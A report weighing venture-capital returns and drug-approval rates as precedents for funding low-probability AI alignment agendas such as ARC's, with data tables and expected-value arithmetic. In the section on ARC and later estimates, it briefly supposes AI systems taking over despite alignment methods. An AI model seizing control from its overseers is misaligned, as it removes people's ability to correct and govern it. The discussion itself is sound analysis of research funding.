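# Venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration as precedents for funding long-shot AI alignment research

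## The argument from risky industries to long-shot alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it improves the systems that companies sell today, and some looks for methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any person. Researchers pursuing such a method may themselves give it one chance in ten, or only a few in a hundred. One defence of funding work at those odds is that venture capitalists, drug companies and mineral explorers also put money into projects that will probably fail, and few people call them irrational for it. The strength of this comparison depends on the odds in those industries, whether investors get their money back, and how closely a research programme resembles a start-up, a drug or a drill hole.

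### What makes an alignment agenda a long shot

Researchers disagree about what alignment is. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match the intentions of its creators or operators, but much current work addresses only behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a still narrower conception, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. The odds of success depend on the definition, because engineers can make a product more reliable by degrees, whereas a method for ensuring that a superhuman system has the intended aims must meet a much harder standard.

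A research agenda is a programme of alignment research built on one main idea about how to solve the problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dozens. In one, called "debate", AI systems argue against each other, on the premise that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In another, researchers are trying to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts. A third is aimed at what the review calls an "alignment moonshot", based on a single theory of learning for humans and machines.

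The agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, shows where the low odds come from. Its main idea is to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic by analysing the network's internal workings, without waiting for the behaviour to turn up in tests, and then to train the network until that estimate is acceptably small. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer lists four ingredients that the plan needs and a fifth that is optional:

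1. estimators that work from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
2. tools that find structure in the weights as training adds it;
3. a way to handle real-world inputs;
4. a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward;
5. optionally, a means of telling when an output looks good for the wrong reasons.

Winer acknowledges that ARC has no non-trivial example for the second ingredient that it fully understands, that it has spent very little time recently on the fourth, and that nobody has turned the fifth into a well-defined conjecture. A plan that needs four independent ingredients, each with a 50% chance of working out, has only about a 6% chance of success, because the probabilities multiply. Not every agenda needs all its parts to work. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* distinguishes problems that require a solution to every subproblem from problems where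 any one solution is enough, and the second kind has much better odds.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives its research agenda roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete. He still wants to pursue it because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI reaches that level, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. OpenAI makes a similar case in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* for its grant of about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. It argues that if the dominant methods fail to scale, foundational work that does not depend on them becomes especially important. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*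 that it approved a larger grant, $160 million, for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. It is the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

### The charge of Pascal's mugging and the reply from precedent

People who object to long shots sometimes call them Pascal's muggings, cases in which a vast promised payoff seems to justify acting on a tiny probability. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, notes that a 10^-20 chance of gaining 10^40 has the same expected value as a certain gain of 10^20, but that treating the two as equivalent when making decisions is counter-intuitive. Friedman, in *Low Probability Gambles*, presents the case for alignment research as a modern variant of Pascal's wager.

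Whether funding long-shot alignment research is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that the funding makes a difference, so a high probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), does not by itself answer the charge. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) gives the example of a stranger in an alley who says that, in exchange for your wallet, he will fix a coin toss God is about to use to send everyone to heaven or to hell. The risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly cannot fix the toss.

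The argument from precedent answers it by example. It has three steps:

1. Venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration fund bets that mostly fail.
2. They are rational to do so.
3. Alignment research is like them in the respects that matter.

If all three steps hold, low odds alone do not make it irrational to fund a long-shot agenda. Whether any particular agenda deserves the money remains open. A critic can challenge each step separately. The failure rates in step one depend on what people count as a bet and as a failure. An industry's existence does not establish step two, because investors can keep funding something that loses them money on average. Someone who accepts both steps can still deny that a research agenda is similar enough to a drug programme for the comparison to hold.

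### Where the argument comes from

The argument's best-known source is an essay on hits-based giving that Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then helped to lead. Hits-based giving is philanthropy that accepts many failed grants because the funder expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. The essay is about philanthropy in general and mentions AI only in passing. Karnofsky says he is open to work that is more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value is high enough, and he suspects that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. His central example compares two $1 million grants that he considers equally promising. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

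Karnofsky supports the approach with some historical successes and an analogy to venture capital, a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes account for most of the returns. A philanthropist has much the same task as an investor: dividing a fixed sum among projects with widely varying outcomes. Karnofsky argues that the approach probably suits philanthropy even better. A foundation need not make a profit or justify itself to a wide audience, so it can back unproven ideas and wait decades for results.

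That last claim is also a reason for caution, because a foundation that chooses badly may never find out, whereas a venture fund will eventually see poor returns. Karnofsky grants that work on policy or scientific research is hard to test in ways that predict success, and that his approach carries a real risk of overconfidence.

He also notes an overlap with an earlier essay by Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) reported that the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth about $10 billion, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of that. A big winner could return 10,000 times the investment, so investors could back a thousand companies that returned nothing for each such winner and still make about ten times their money. Graham added that the best start-up ideas look bad at first, because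 if they were obviously good someone would already have acted on them. This idea is popular with backers of unfashionable research, but they need to remember, as investors do, that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad.

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, restates the position more cautiously in *Hits-Based Giving*, using the same two grants and the same analogy. It now expects many of its grants to perform about as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants in some cases. It also declines to fund a project if it is unsure what "success" would look like.

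### Expected value and the break-even probability

All of these writers rely on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky's risky grant has an expected value of 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 500 deaths prevented, the same as the safe grant.

A bet that either pays off or returns nothing has a break-even probability equal to its cost divided by its payoff if it succeeds. Below that chance of success, the bet loses money on average. For example, if a bet costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of working, a $20 million payoff gives an expected value of $1 million, which only recovers the stake. The bet must therefore return more than 20 times its cost to be worth making. At a 1% chance, it must return more than 100 times its cost. Whether a probability is high enough depends on the size of the payoff relative to the cost.

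The cost of a philanthropist's grant is best measured by what the same money would have done elsewhere. If Karnofsky's second grant had a 5% chance of success instead of 10%, it would prevent 250 deaths on average, which is far better than nothing but half as good as the safe grant. Alignment funders face the same comparison. In a reply to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said he sees one of the main arguments against a project like his as the possibility, which he considers quite real, that existing methods could work in principle but AI takes over anyway because developers applied them badly. In that case, the money would have done more good if spent on applying them well.

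An error in the estimated chance of success also matters more when the chance is small. Suppose a funder's estimate is four percentage points too high. Correcting an estimate of 60% raises the required return from about 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost, while correcting an estimate of 5% raises it from 20 to 100 times. If Coefficient Giving's estimates are too optimistic, as it suspects, the error would therefore matter most for the long shots.

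### Why a success rate needs a unit, a starting stage and a definition

A success rate depends on which bets are counted, from what stage, and what result counts as success. Without those details, it can be almost any number. Graham once calculated that 33 of the 35 companies in one Y Combinator batch that tried to raise money from investors had succeeded, a rate of 94%. One more company was already profitable and did not try. But Graham also thought that probably at most one company in any batch would have a significant effect on Y Combinator's returns. By that definition of success, the rate for the same batch of 36 would be under 3%.

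The figure also depends on where the count starts. Those 36 companies had already passed Y Combinator's selection interviews, so a count that began with every applicant would give a lower figure. Similarly, a drug programme that enters human trials has already survived years of laboratory work in which many candidates drop out.

Whether a bet is a long shot also depends on what counts as one bet, which could be a prospect, a drug programme, a company, a grant, an agenda or a whole portfolio. An agenda with a 5% chance of success is a long shot, but a funder who backs twenty such agendas has a 64% chance of at least one success if their fates are independent, which is a rather safe bet by that measure. The choice of unit can even decide whether something looks like a Pascal's mugging. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* points out that a rule against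 acting below some fixed probability could stop one person from taking on a project but let a group of 100 go ahead with it.

Alignment estimates vary in the same way. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less likely than not that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He also estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller paths to impact, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which can be read as a one in 250 chance that the work prevents a takeover. Anyone comparing "alignment research" with the approval rate for new drugs has to say which of these numbers they are using. Definitions of success can also be generous. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the goal as faster progress towards alignment or evidence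 of why it is hard, so the organisation could meet its goal by finding an obstacle.

### Four differences to test

The third step of the argument faces four possible objections, each a difference between the industries and alignment research.

Firms in these industries fund many projects. An investor with 36 companies has 36 chances at a winner, and a single winner can cover the losses on the rest. Alignment funders can also back several agendas, but those may succeed or fail together. Christiano describes many current methods as highly correlated, so that one unlucky fact about how training shapes AI systems could make a whole family of them fail.

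Commercial payoffs are also limited, and investors can estimate what a mine or a drug would earn and later check the estimate against sales. An averted catastrophe has no market price. If a funder values it highly enough, the break-even probability falls towards zero and almost any proposal passes, a problem that critics call Pascal's mugging.

Drug companies and mineral explorers start with cheap tests and stop if the results are bad, so most failures cost far less than a full attempt. Funders of alignment research can limit their losses this way only if an agenda's flaws show up early, and some flaws may stay hidden until someone applies the method to the powerful systems it was meant for.

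Finally, the industries can count their past results. An analyst estimating the odds for a new drug programme can start from a base rate, the frequency of success among past programmes judged similar. Nobody has yet succeeded or failed at aligning a broadly superhuman AI system, so Christiano's 10% rests on his judgement of the problem rather than on a base rate.

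## Venture capital: most companies lose money and a few pay for the rest

Karnofsky and Graham both argued from venture capital, so this report examines its record first. A venture capital fund is a pool of money that professional managers invest in young private companies. The investors who supply the money, known as limited partners, include pension funds, endowments and foundations, and they commit it for about ten years. *Power Laws in Venture*, an essay on the investing blog Reaction Wheel, says managers usually choose their companies in the first two or three years and have the remaining seven or eight to turn the stakes into cash. Most funds hold no more than 20 to 40 companies.

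Managers buy newly issued shares in a series of financing rounds. At the seed round, a company may be little more than its founders and an idea. Later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on, usually raise more money at a higher price if the company is doing well. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so a fund profits when a larger company buys the start-up, or when the start-up lists on a stock market and the fund can sell its shares. A fund can lose no more than it invested in a company, but its possible gain has no fixed limit. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999. By the time it sold in 2005, the stake was worth over $4 billion, 320 times the cost (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, 2014).

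### How often start-ups lose money

Kerr and colleagues also studied every US start-up in a commercial database that received its first round of early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. They divided each company's value at exit (a sale, a stock market listing or a bankruptcy) by the total that venture investors had put in. About 55% of the companies returned less than investors had put in. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross returns for the whole period.

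The database has no exit value for many of the companies, so Kerr and colleagues had to assume some returns. They assumed that investors received 1.5 times their cost if a company had been acquired at an unreported price, and 0.25 times if it was still listed as private but had raised nothing for three years. They report that the results hold for a wide range of other values, including an average of twice the cost, which they consider implausible. Their research suggests that most of the unpriced acquisitions were fire sales. If so, many losses were counted as modest gains, and the true share of companies that lost money is above 55%. The assumptions affect the 6% figure less, because both values are far below five times cost.

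In other samples, a slightly larger share of investments lost money. Kerr and colleagues cite work by William Sahlman on 11 early-stage venture firms, which lost money on 64% of their investments and earned about 60% of their gross returns from the best 8%. Kerr and colleagues also obtained the records of one large firm with an excellent reputation, which lost money on 62% of its investments.

The largest of these counts comes from the investment firm Correlation Ventures and covers over 21,000 financings in the decade to 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that about 65% of them returned less than investors had paid, and only 4% returned ten times the money or more. These results are much worse than the split that Levine, a venture capitalist, and many others in the business had used to describe a typical successful portfolio, in which a third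 of the companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well.

| Count | What it covers | Lost money | Large wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | US start-ups first funded 1985–2009 | about 55% | 6% above 5 times |
| Sahlman | Investments by 11 early-stage firms | 64% | 8% above 5 times |
| Kerr and colleagues | Investments by one successful firm | 62% | 10% above 5 times |
| Levine | Over 21,000 financings | 65% | 10% at 5 times or more; 4% at 10 times or more |

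These counts use different units. A company that raises five rounds appears once in the count of start-ups but five times among the financings, and a company can make money for its seed investors but lose it for those who bought late at a high price. Even so, the results are fairly similar, with between 55% and 65% of venture bets losing money and between 6% and 10% returning at least five times the stake.

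Levine calculated the return for a hypothetical fund that invests $100 million equally in 20 companies and gets exactly the average spread of outcomes. It ends up with about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year. Big winners make up 4% of the companies, or 0.8 of a company in a fund of 20, and supply almost $100 million of the proceeds. Without that money, the fund would not return its investors' capital after fees.

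A venture fund holds too few companies to count on earning the average return. If each investment had an independent 4% chance of returning tenfold, about 44% of funds with 20 companies would have no such winner, and their results would be much worse than those of the other funds.

### The power law and the infinite average

Investors often describe this pattern as a power law, a distribution in which a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. The best-known evidence comes from AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) analyzes 1,808 investments that AngelList users made before a company's Series C round. Each investment was at least a year old and had either ended or changed in value. Many of the returns were therefore estimates based on the price later investors paid.

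Under a power law, the relative frequency of a return multiple x is C × x^-α, where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and α determines how quickly large multiples become rare. Othman fitted the formula to the profitable investments only and found an α of about 2.3. At that value, each doubling of the multiple cuts the number of investments that reach it by about 60%. Of every 100 investments that return at least five times their cost, about 41 return at least ten times, 16 at least twenty times and 7 at least forty times.

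Large outcomes are much rarer under a bell curve than under a power law. Reaction Wheel gives the example of American men's heights, where perhaps one man in a billion would be taller than 7 feet 4 inches. A more plausible alternative to the power law is the log-normal distribution, which would result if company values rose and fell by random percentages. In Othman's data, it matched returns up to about ten times the investment but predicted too few bigger winners. The best investment had returned more than 100 times its cost, which the log-normal curve made virtually impossible. This is decent evidence for the power law, though it depends on a few extreme cases. Reaction Wheel acknowledges that the two distributions are hard to tell apart and that not everyone accepts the power law.

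Reaction Wheel also gives a simple explanation of why a power law might appear. Suppose every company's value grows at the same steady rate g, and the time until its exit is random (exponentially distributed) with an average of i years. Most companies exit early with small gains, and the few that keep growing for a long time become very large. The exponent α is then 1 + 1/(g × i). With growth of 26% a year, compounded continuously, and an average of four years to exit, α is 1.96.

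The difference between 1.96 and 2.3 matters because the average is finite only if α is above 2. When α is exactly 2, each doubling of the multiple halves the number of investments that reach it. Investments that return between 10 and 20 times their cost are then half as common as those that return between 5 and 10 times, but they return twice as much, so both groups add the same amount to the average. The group from 20 to 40 times adds the same amount again, as does each later doubling, so the total grows without limit. If α is below 2, each larger group adds more than the one before. At Othman's 2.3, each adds about a fifth less, and the total is finite.

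If the average return were infinite, an investor's average would tend to rise with the number of investments, because a larger sample is likely to contain a bigger winner. Othman notes that any early-stage investment would then be worth making at any price, an implication he calls unsettling. No real start-up can be worth more than the world economy, so no real average is infinite, and a formula that justifies paying any price has the same defect as a Pascal's mugging. Still, when α is near 2, the average of a few hundred past investments is a poor guide, because it depends heavily on whether the sample happened to include a company like Google.

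It is also unclear whether the figure for venture capital is above or below 2. Reaction Wheel lists 16 estimates from 1.68 to 2.27, based variously on investment returns, company values and revenue growth. Most are below 2, but Reaction Wheel calculated several from summary charts and puts their error at 0.1 to 0.2.

### The case for buying every credible deal

Given these extremes, Othman's *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019) concludes that seed investors would raise their expected return by putting money into every credible deal. The paper analyses thousands of deals from seven years of AngelList's records. Start-ups grow fastest in the first year after a seed round, and seed investments have the longest time to compound, so the winners are larger than in later rounds. An investor who backs every credible deal will own the best one, while an investor who selects will eventually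 turn it down. If the possible gain has no limit, neither does the loss from that refusal, which Othman calls a "theoretically infinite" regret.

In *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), a Kauffman Fellows interview, Othman argued that without perfect foresight, any selective policy will eventually do worse than buying the whole market. Since that could take a long time and funds last about ten years, he simulated ten-year periods of seed investing. He found that fewer than 10% of investors would beat the market, even if they had some skill.

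His later study tested small portfolios. He drew ten investments at random from the 1,808, repeated this 50,000 times, and compared the results with the market, meaning an equal stake in all 1,808. The market did better than 66% of the random portfolios before fees and 74% after fees were deducted from both. The most common outcome was a small gain, well below the market's, because ten picks usually contained no outsize winner. The best portfolio returned about 19 times its cost. Because the picks were random, the experiment measures the cost of holding few companies, but not whether good managers earn that cost back.

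Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, also believes that returns follow a power law, but he concludes that a fund should hold only seven or eight companies, each with a chance of returning tenfold. According to Reaction Wheel, he objects to buying widely because too few businesses deserve a high degree of conviction. The disagreement is mostly about how many promising start-ups exist. If hundreds have a real chance of becoming enormous, a broad portfolio catches more of them, but if only a dozen do, the other purchases dilute the return. Othman's word "credible" also leaves open how many start-ups qualify. The deals in his data had already found backers on AngelList, so even "buying everything" begins after someone has filtered out the weakest proposals.

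AngelList has a commercial interest in Othman's conclusion. He says it typically takes 20% of the profit on each successful investment made through the platform, so it gains when people invest in more deals. It also sells services to fund managers, and an affiliated adviser runs a venture fund called USVC. In 2019 it proposed that US regulators change their rules to let ordinary savers buy broad venture index funds. The data and the valuations are also AngelList's own, though none of this makes the arithmetic wrong. The company returned to the subject in September 2026 with an article titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*.

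### What investors in funds have received

Most investors cannot buy the whole market or choose start-ups themselves, so their returns depend on which fund they choose. The usual measure of a fund's performance is total value to paid-in capital, which is the cash the fund has paid out plus the estimated value of what it still owns, divided by the money investors have put in. A ratio of 2 means the fund has doubled its investors' money, at least on paper. Many in the industry consider a fund with a ratio of 3 exemplary.

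Carta provides software to start-ups and funds. Its *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 customers, all US-style venture funds started between 2017 and 2025, most of them with less than $100 million. At the end of 2025, the median fund from 2017 stood at 1.89 times the money paid in, and the top tenth stood at 4.08 or higher. For funds started in 2019, the median was 1.33 and the threshold for the top tenth was 3.01. A quarter of the 2019 funds were at 1.02 or lower, so after about six years they had roughly broken even or lost money.

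A multiple doesn't show how long an investment took to earn its return. Doubling your money in five years is a return of about 15% a year, while doubling it in ten is about 7%. Funds measure annual returns by the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which an investment's discounted gains equal its discounted costs. In Carta's *VC Fund Performance* for the first quarter of 2026, the top tenth of funds earned more than 20% a year for every starting year from 2017 to 2024 except 2021. The threshold for the top quarter was never above 15.5%. At the end of 2025, the median funds from 2021 and 2022 were earning only 1.4% and 0.7% a year, although young funds usually show low returns before their companies have had time to grow.

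Very little of this is cash. By the end of March 2026, fewer than 20% of the 2017 and 2018 funds on Carta had paid out as much as investors had put in. Othman (2026), in *Fund Benchmarks*, reported similar results for funds on AngelList. By July 2026, the median 2017 fund had paid out 34 cents for each dollar it had received, and its estimated total value had fallen by about a quarter since early 2022. According to AngelList, a 2017 fund ranked in the top tenth in mid-2025 if it had paid out just 1.09 times what investors had put in.

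The remaining value is estimated and can change quickly. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* put the threshold for the top tenth of 2017 funds at 3.52, and three months later it was 4.08. The databases also differ because each covers the funds that use its owner's services. AngelList's median 2017 fund showed a return of 17% a year in mid-2025, which would have placed it in the top quarter of funds from any starting year in Carta's early 2026 figures. "The typical fund" is therefore a rather loose term, but the gap between the middle and the top appears in both databases.

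Economists use a measure called the public market equivalent to compare a fund's returns with what its limited partners would have earned from listed shares. They calculate what would have happened if every payment into and out of the fund had gone into and out of a stock index on the same date, then compare the results. For example, a fund might take $100 at the start and pay back $189 at the end. If the index doubled over that period, the fund scores 189/200, or about 0.95, and its investors would have done better with the index. If the index rose by half, the fund scores 189/150, or 1.26.

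Carta has compared venture funds with public markets only in general terms. Crowdfund Insider's *Portion of New VC funds with $100M+ in Commitments Holds Steady* (2026) quotes Carta's view that top-tier funds from 2017 and 2018 are on track to beat public markets, while most recent funds are well below that mark. This does not support the idea that an ordinary venture fund has recently been a better investment than the stock market.

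### What Anthropic's listing did for its backers

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, making it a clear example of one holding dominating a fund's results.

The venture firm Menlo Ventures first backed Anthropic in 2023, when Anthropic had no product or revenue. By June 2026 Menlo had invested roughly $1 billion, and the success of that one investment helped it raise the largest sum in its 50-year history, according to *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026). At the IPO offer price, Menlo and another firm, Lightspeed, each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). If Menlo had invested nothing more since June, its stake was worth about 25 times what it had put in.

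Smaller firms did well too. Sound Ventures began with $35 million in 2023 and eventually invested about $435 million in Anthropic. John (2026), in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*, values the holding at about 16 times its cost. Notable Capital did not invest until March 2025, when Anthropic was already worth $61.5 billion. It invested roughly 10% of the US part of a fund of more than $1 billion, and Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, puts the gain at about 15 times. On those figures, this holding would repay the whole US part of the fund 1.5 times even if every other company in it became worthless.

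Investors were not sure that backing Anthropic would be profitable. In an internal memo in April 2024, investors at Bessemer Venture Partners, which had turned down Google in 1999, warned that they could lose some or all of their money. The firm held about $10 billion of Anthropic stock when the company listed. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, passed on Anthropic in 2023 and now calls that a "mistake", as Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (2026).

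These gains are still mostly on paper, and the shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell 8.5% the next. The gains also can't be used to estimate a fund's odds of success, because journalists write about the firms that owned the winner. A fund that did not own Anthropic gained nothing from the listing. Foley's *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data means for founders*, a law firm's reading of industry figures from before the listing, described the widest spread between funds since the dot-com era: among the newest funds, the median was worth less than investors had paid in, while the top tenth had huge paper gains.

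### What a success rate of a few per cent refers to

A few per cent of venture investments become large wins, but between 35% and 45% at least return the money. People who defend long-shot research by pointing to venture capital usually have the lower figure in mind as the success rate. For an alignment agenda, that figure corresponds to the chance of reaching its most ambitious goal, such as Christiano's 10% for ARC, not the chance of producing anything useful.

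Middling outcomes also matter to a fund's finances. In the data of Kerr and colleagues, companies that returned five times the money or less still produced about half of all gross returns. In Levine's imaginary fund, the tenfold winners returned about 25 times their cost on average, and a 4% chance of 25 times the stake is worth only the stake. If every other company had returned nothing, the fund would have just got its $100 million back after ten years, before fees. A research agenda that achieves either everything or nothing is therefore a worse bet than a start-up with the same chance of a large win, unless its payoff is larger relative to its cost. An agenda whose partial results are useful in themselves is more like the companies venture capitalists invest in.

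The precedent is also weaker for a new research funder than for the most successful venture firms, because a new funder has no record that would place it among them. Menlo's return on Anthropic came from one of the most successful investments ever made, and the 4.08 threshold is for the top tenth of one year's funds. The median fund is a fairer comparison. By the end of 2025, the median fund started in 2017 had turned each dollar it received into $1.89, and the median fund started in 2019 had turned each dollar into $1.33, mostly on paper.

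## Drug development: about one programme in fifteen is approved

The odds of success are easier to count in drug development than in venture capital, where success is a matter of degree, because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. The usual measure is the likelihood of approval, the chance that a programme entering the first phase of human trials eventually wins approval. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a company testing the same drug against asthma and arthritis has two programmes.

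### From the laboratory to the regulator

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on it, then modify the best one until it seems suitable as a drug. Researchers then test it in animals, which regulators have traditionally required before trials in people.

Human trials have three phases. In Phase I, researchers mainly test whether the drug is safe, traditionally in healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they test whether it works against a particular disease. In Phase III, they test it on more patients and compare it with other treatments. If the results are good enough, the company applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell the drug.

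*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives pass rates for each stage, based on 10,954 programmes that the data company Citeline tracked between 2014 and 2023. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates.

| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 programmes | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
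| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 | 92% |

Multiplying the four pass rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918, or about 0.067. Roughly one programme in 15 that enters human trials reaches the market.

In these counts, a programme passes a phase when the company takes it into the next one. A drug that works can therefore still "fail" because a competitor has a better one or too few people would buy it. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 publications that gave reasons for failure and found that about 77% of failures were biological, mostly because the drug was unsafe or did too little. The rest were commercial, strategic or undisclosed. Several of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and a high biological share supports their argument that animal tests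 predict human results badly. But they counted every undisclosed reason as non-biological, which lowers that share.

### Why the rate has fallen

Estimates of the likelihood of approval from the same database have fallen with each analysis, from 10.4% in a 2014 article to 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and then 6.7% in Chancellor's.

This is partly because companies now give up sooner. Over 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Chancellor says companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug is working, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials.

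Early stopping can't explain the whole fall, though. If a company stops a drug in Phase I that would otherwise have failed in Phase II, the Phase I pass rate goes down, the Phase II rate goes up, and the overall likelihood of approval stays the same. In Citeline's data, however, the Phase II and Phase III rates also fell. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a shorter version of the analysis published by Citeline's parent company, also concedes that Phase I is still largely a safety test and that early stopping doesn't fully account for the drop in its pass rate.

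The remaining explanations are that the bets themselves have got worse. Companies may have used up the easier targets, and each new drug has to improve on a growing number of older ones. Many companies also pursue the same idea at once, and most then find no market for their version. A growing share of programmes are for cancer, where the likelihood of approval is 4.7%, compared with 19.1% for blood diseases. Chancellor suggests that a falling rate might be welcome if it means companies are taking on harder diseases instead of making slight variations on existing drugs. That's possible, but the rate would also fall if companies were choosing badly.

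Over a longer period the decline looks smaller. Filipova and colleagues collected failure rates going back to 1963 and averaged them by decade. About 90% of drugs entering trials failed in the 1960s, about 80% in the 1980s and about 91% in the 2010s. The early figures come from small surveys, often of fewer than 100 drugs, so the improvement in the 1980s may be partly noise. Still, the failure rate has been roughly 80% or more for six decades.

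Success rates may have risen recently. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average of 42% in 2025, up from 31% in 2024. But this is the success rate of individual trials, not whole programmes, and it covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, a threshold that favours diseases where trials succeeded.

### How the count changes the odds

Someone who wants a higher number can count drugs instead of programmes. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, took 18 large companies and divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2022 by the number of drugs the companies tested in people over the same period. The average company had a rate of 14.3%, about twice Chancellor's figure. (Pooling all 2,092 drugs and 274 approvals gives 13.1%, because some of the companies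 with the most drugs had below-average rates.)

The two results are compatible. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and it works against one, the success rate is one in four when counted by programme but one in one when counted by drug. Schuhmacher and colleagues also left out the small biotechnology firms that make up much of the industry. They suggest that these firms may have lower success rates because they take more risks and have fewer resources.

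The method of calculation matters almost as much. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) compared two methods using trial records from 2000 to 2015. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate phases, as Chancellor did, gave a 6.9% likelihood of approval, while following each programme from start to finish gave 13.8%. The difference comes from gaps in the records. If a programme has Phase I and Phase III trials on file but no Phase II trial, Wong and colleagues assume it passed Phase II, whereas multiplying phase rates misses that success. With complete records the two methods would agree. Chancellor's 6.7% could therefore be too low, depending on how many transitions are missing from Citeline's database.

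Wong and colleagues also calculated a rate of 21.6% for lead indications, which count only the main disease for which a company is developing each drug. This measure can overstate the industry's success. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, point out that in an earlier study using the same idea, the lead indication could change if the first choice failed and another moved ahead, which raises the rate.

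All of these counts begin with human trials. Kimmitt and Vieira's review includes two studies that start earlier. Paul and colleagues (2010) used data from 13 large companies and from Eli Lilly, where they worked, to estimate pass rates for eight stages, beginning with the search for a compound that acts on the target. The four laboratory and animal stages have pass rates of 80%, 75%, 85% and 69%. By these estimates, about 35% of projects reach human trials and about 4% reach launch.

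Pammolli and colleagues (2020) arrived at much worse odds. In their data for 2010–13, only 10.5% of projects got through preclinical testing, the last stage before human trials. The pass rates for the later stages multiply to about 2%, so the overall chance is about 0.2%, or one in 500. Their database covers projects from universities and other non-industrial institutions as well as companies, and the non-industrial projects failed more often at nearly every stage. Kimmitt and Vieira note that the pass rates are well below other published estimates.

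The success rate is lowest when counted from individual chemicals. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an estimate from EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, that one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines.

| Estimate | What counts as one bet | Counted from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | A drug for its main disease | Phase I | 21.6% |
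| Schuhmacher and colleagues | A drug at a large company | Phase I | 14.3% |
| Wong and colleagues | A drug for one disease | Phase I | 13.8% |
| Chancellor | A drug for one disease | Phase I | 6.7% |
| Paul and colleagues | A research project | Search for a compound | about 4% |
| Pammolli and colleagues | A research project | Preclinical testing | about 0.2% |
| EFPIA | A substance | Synthesis | 0.01–0.02% |

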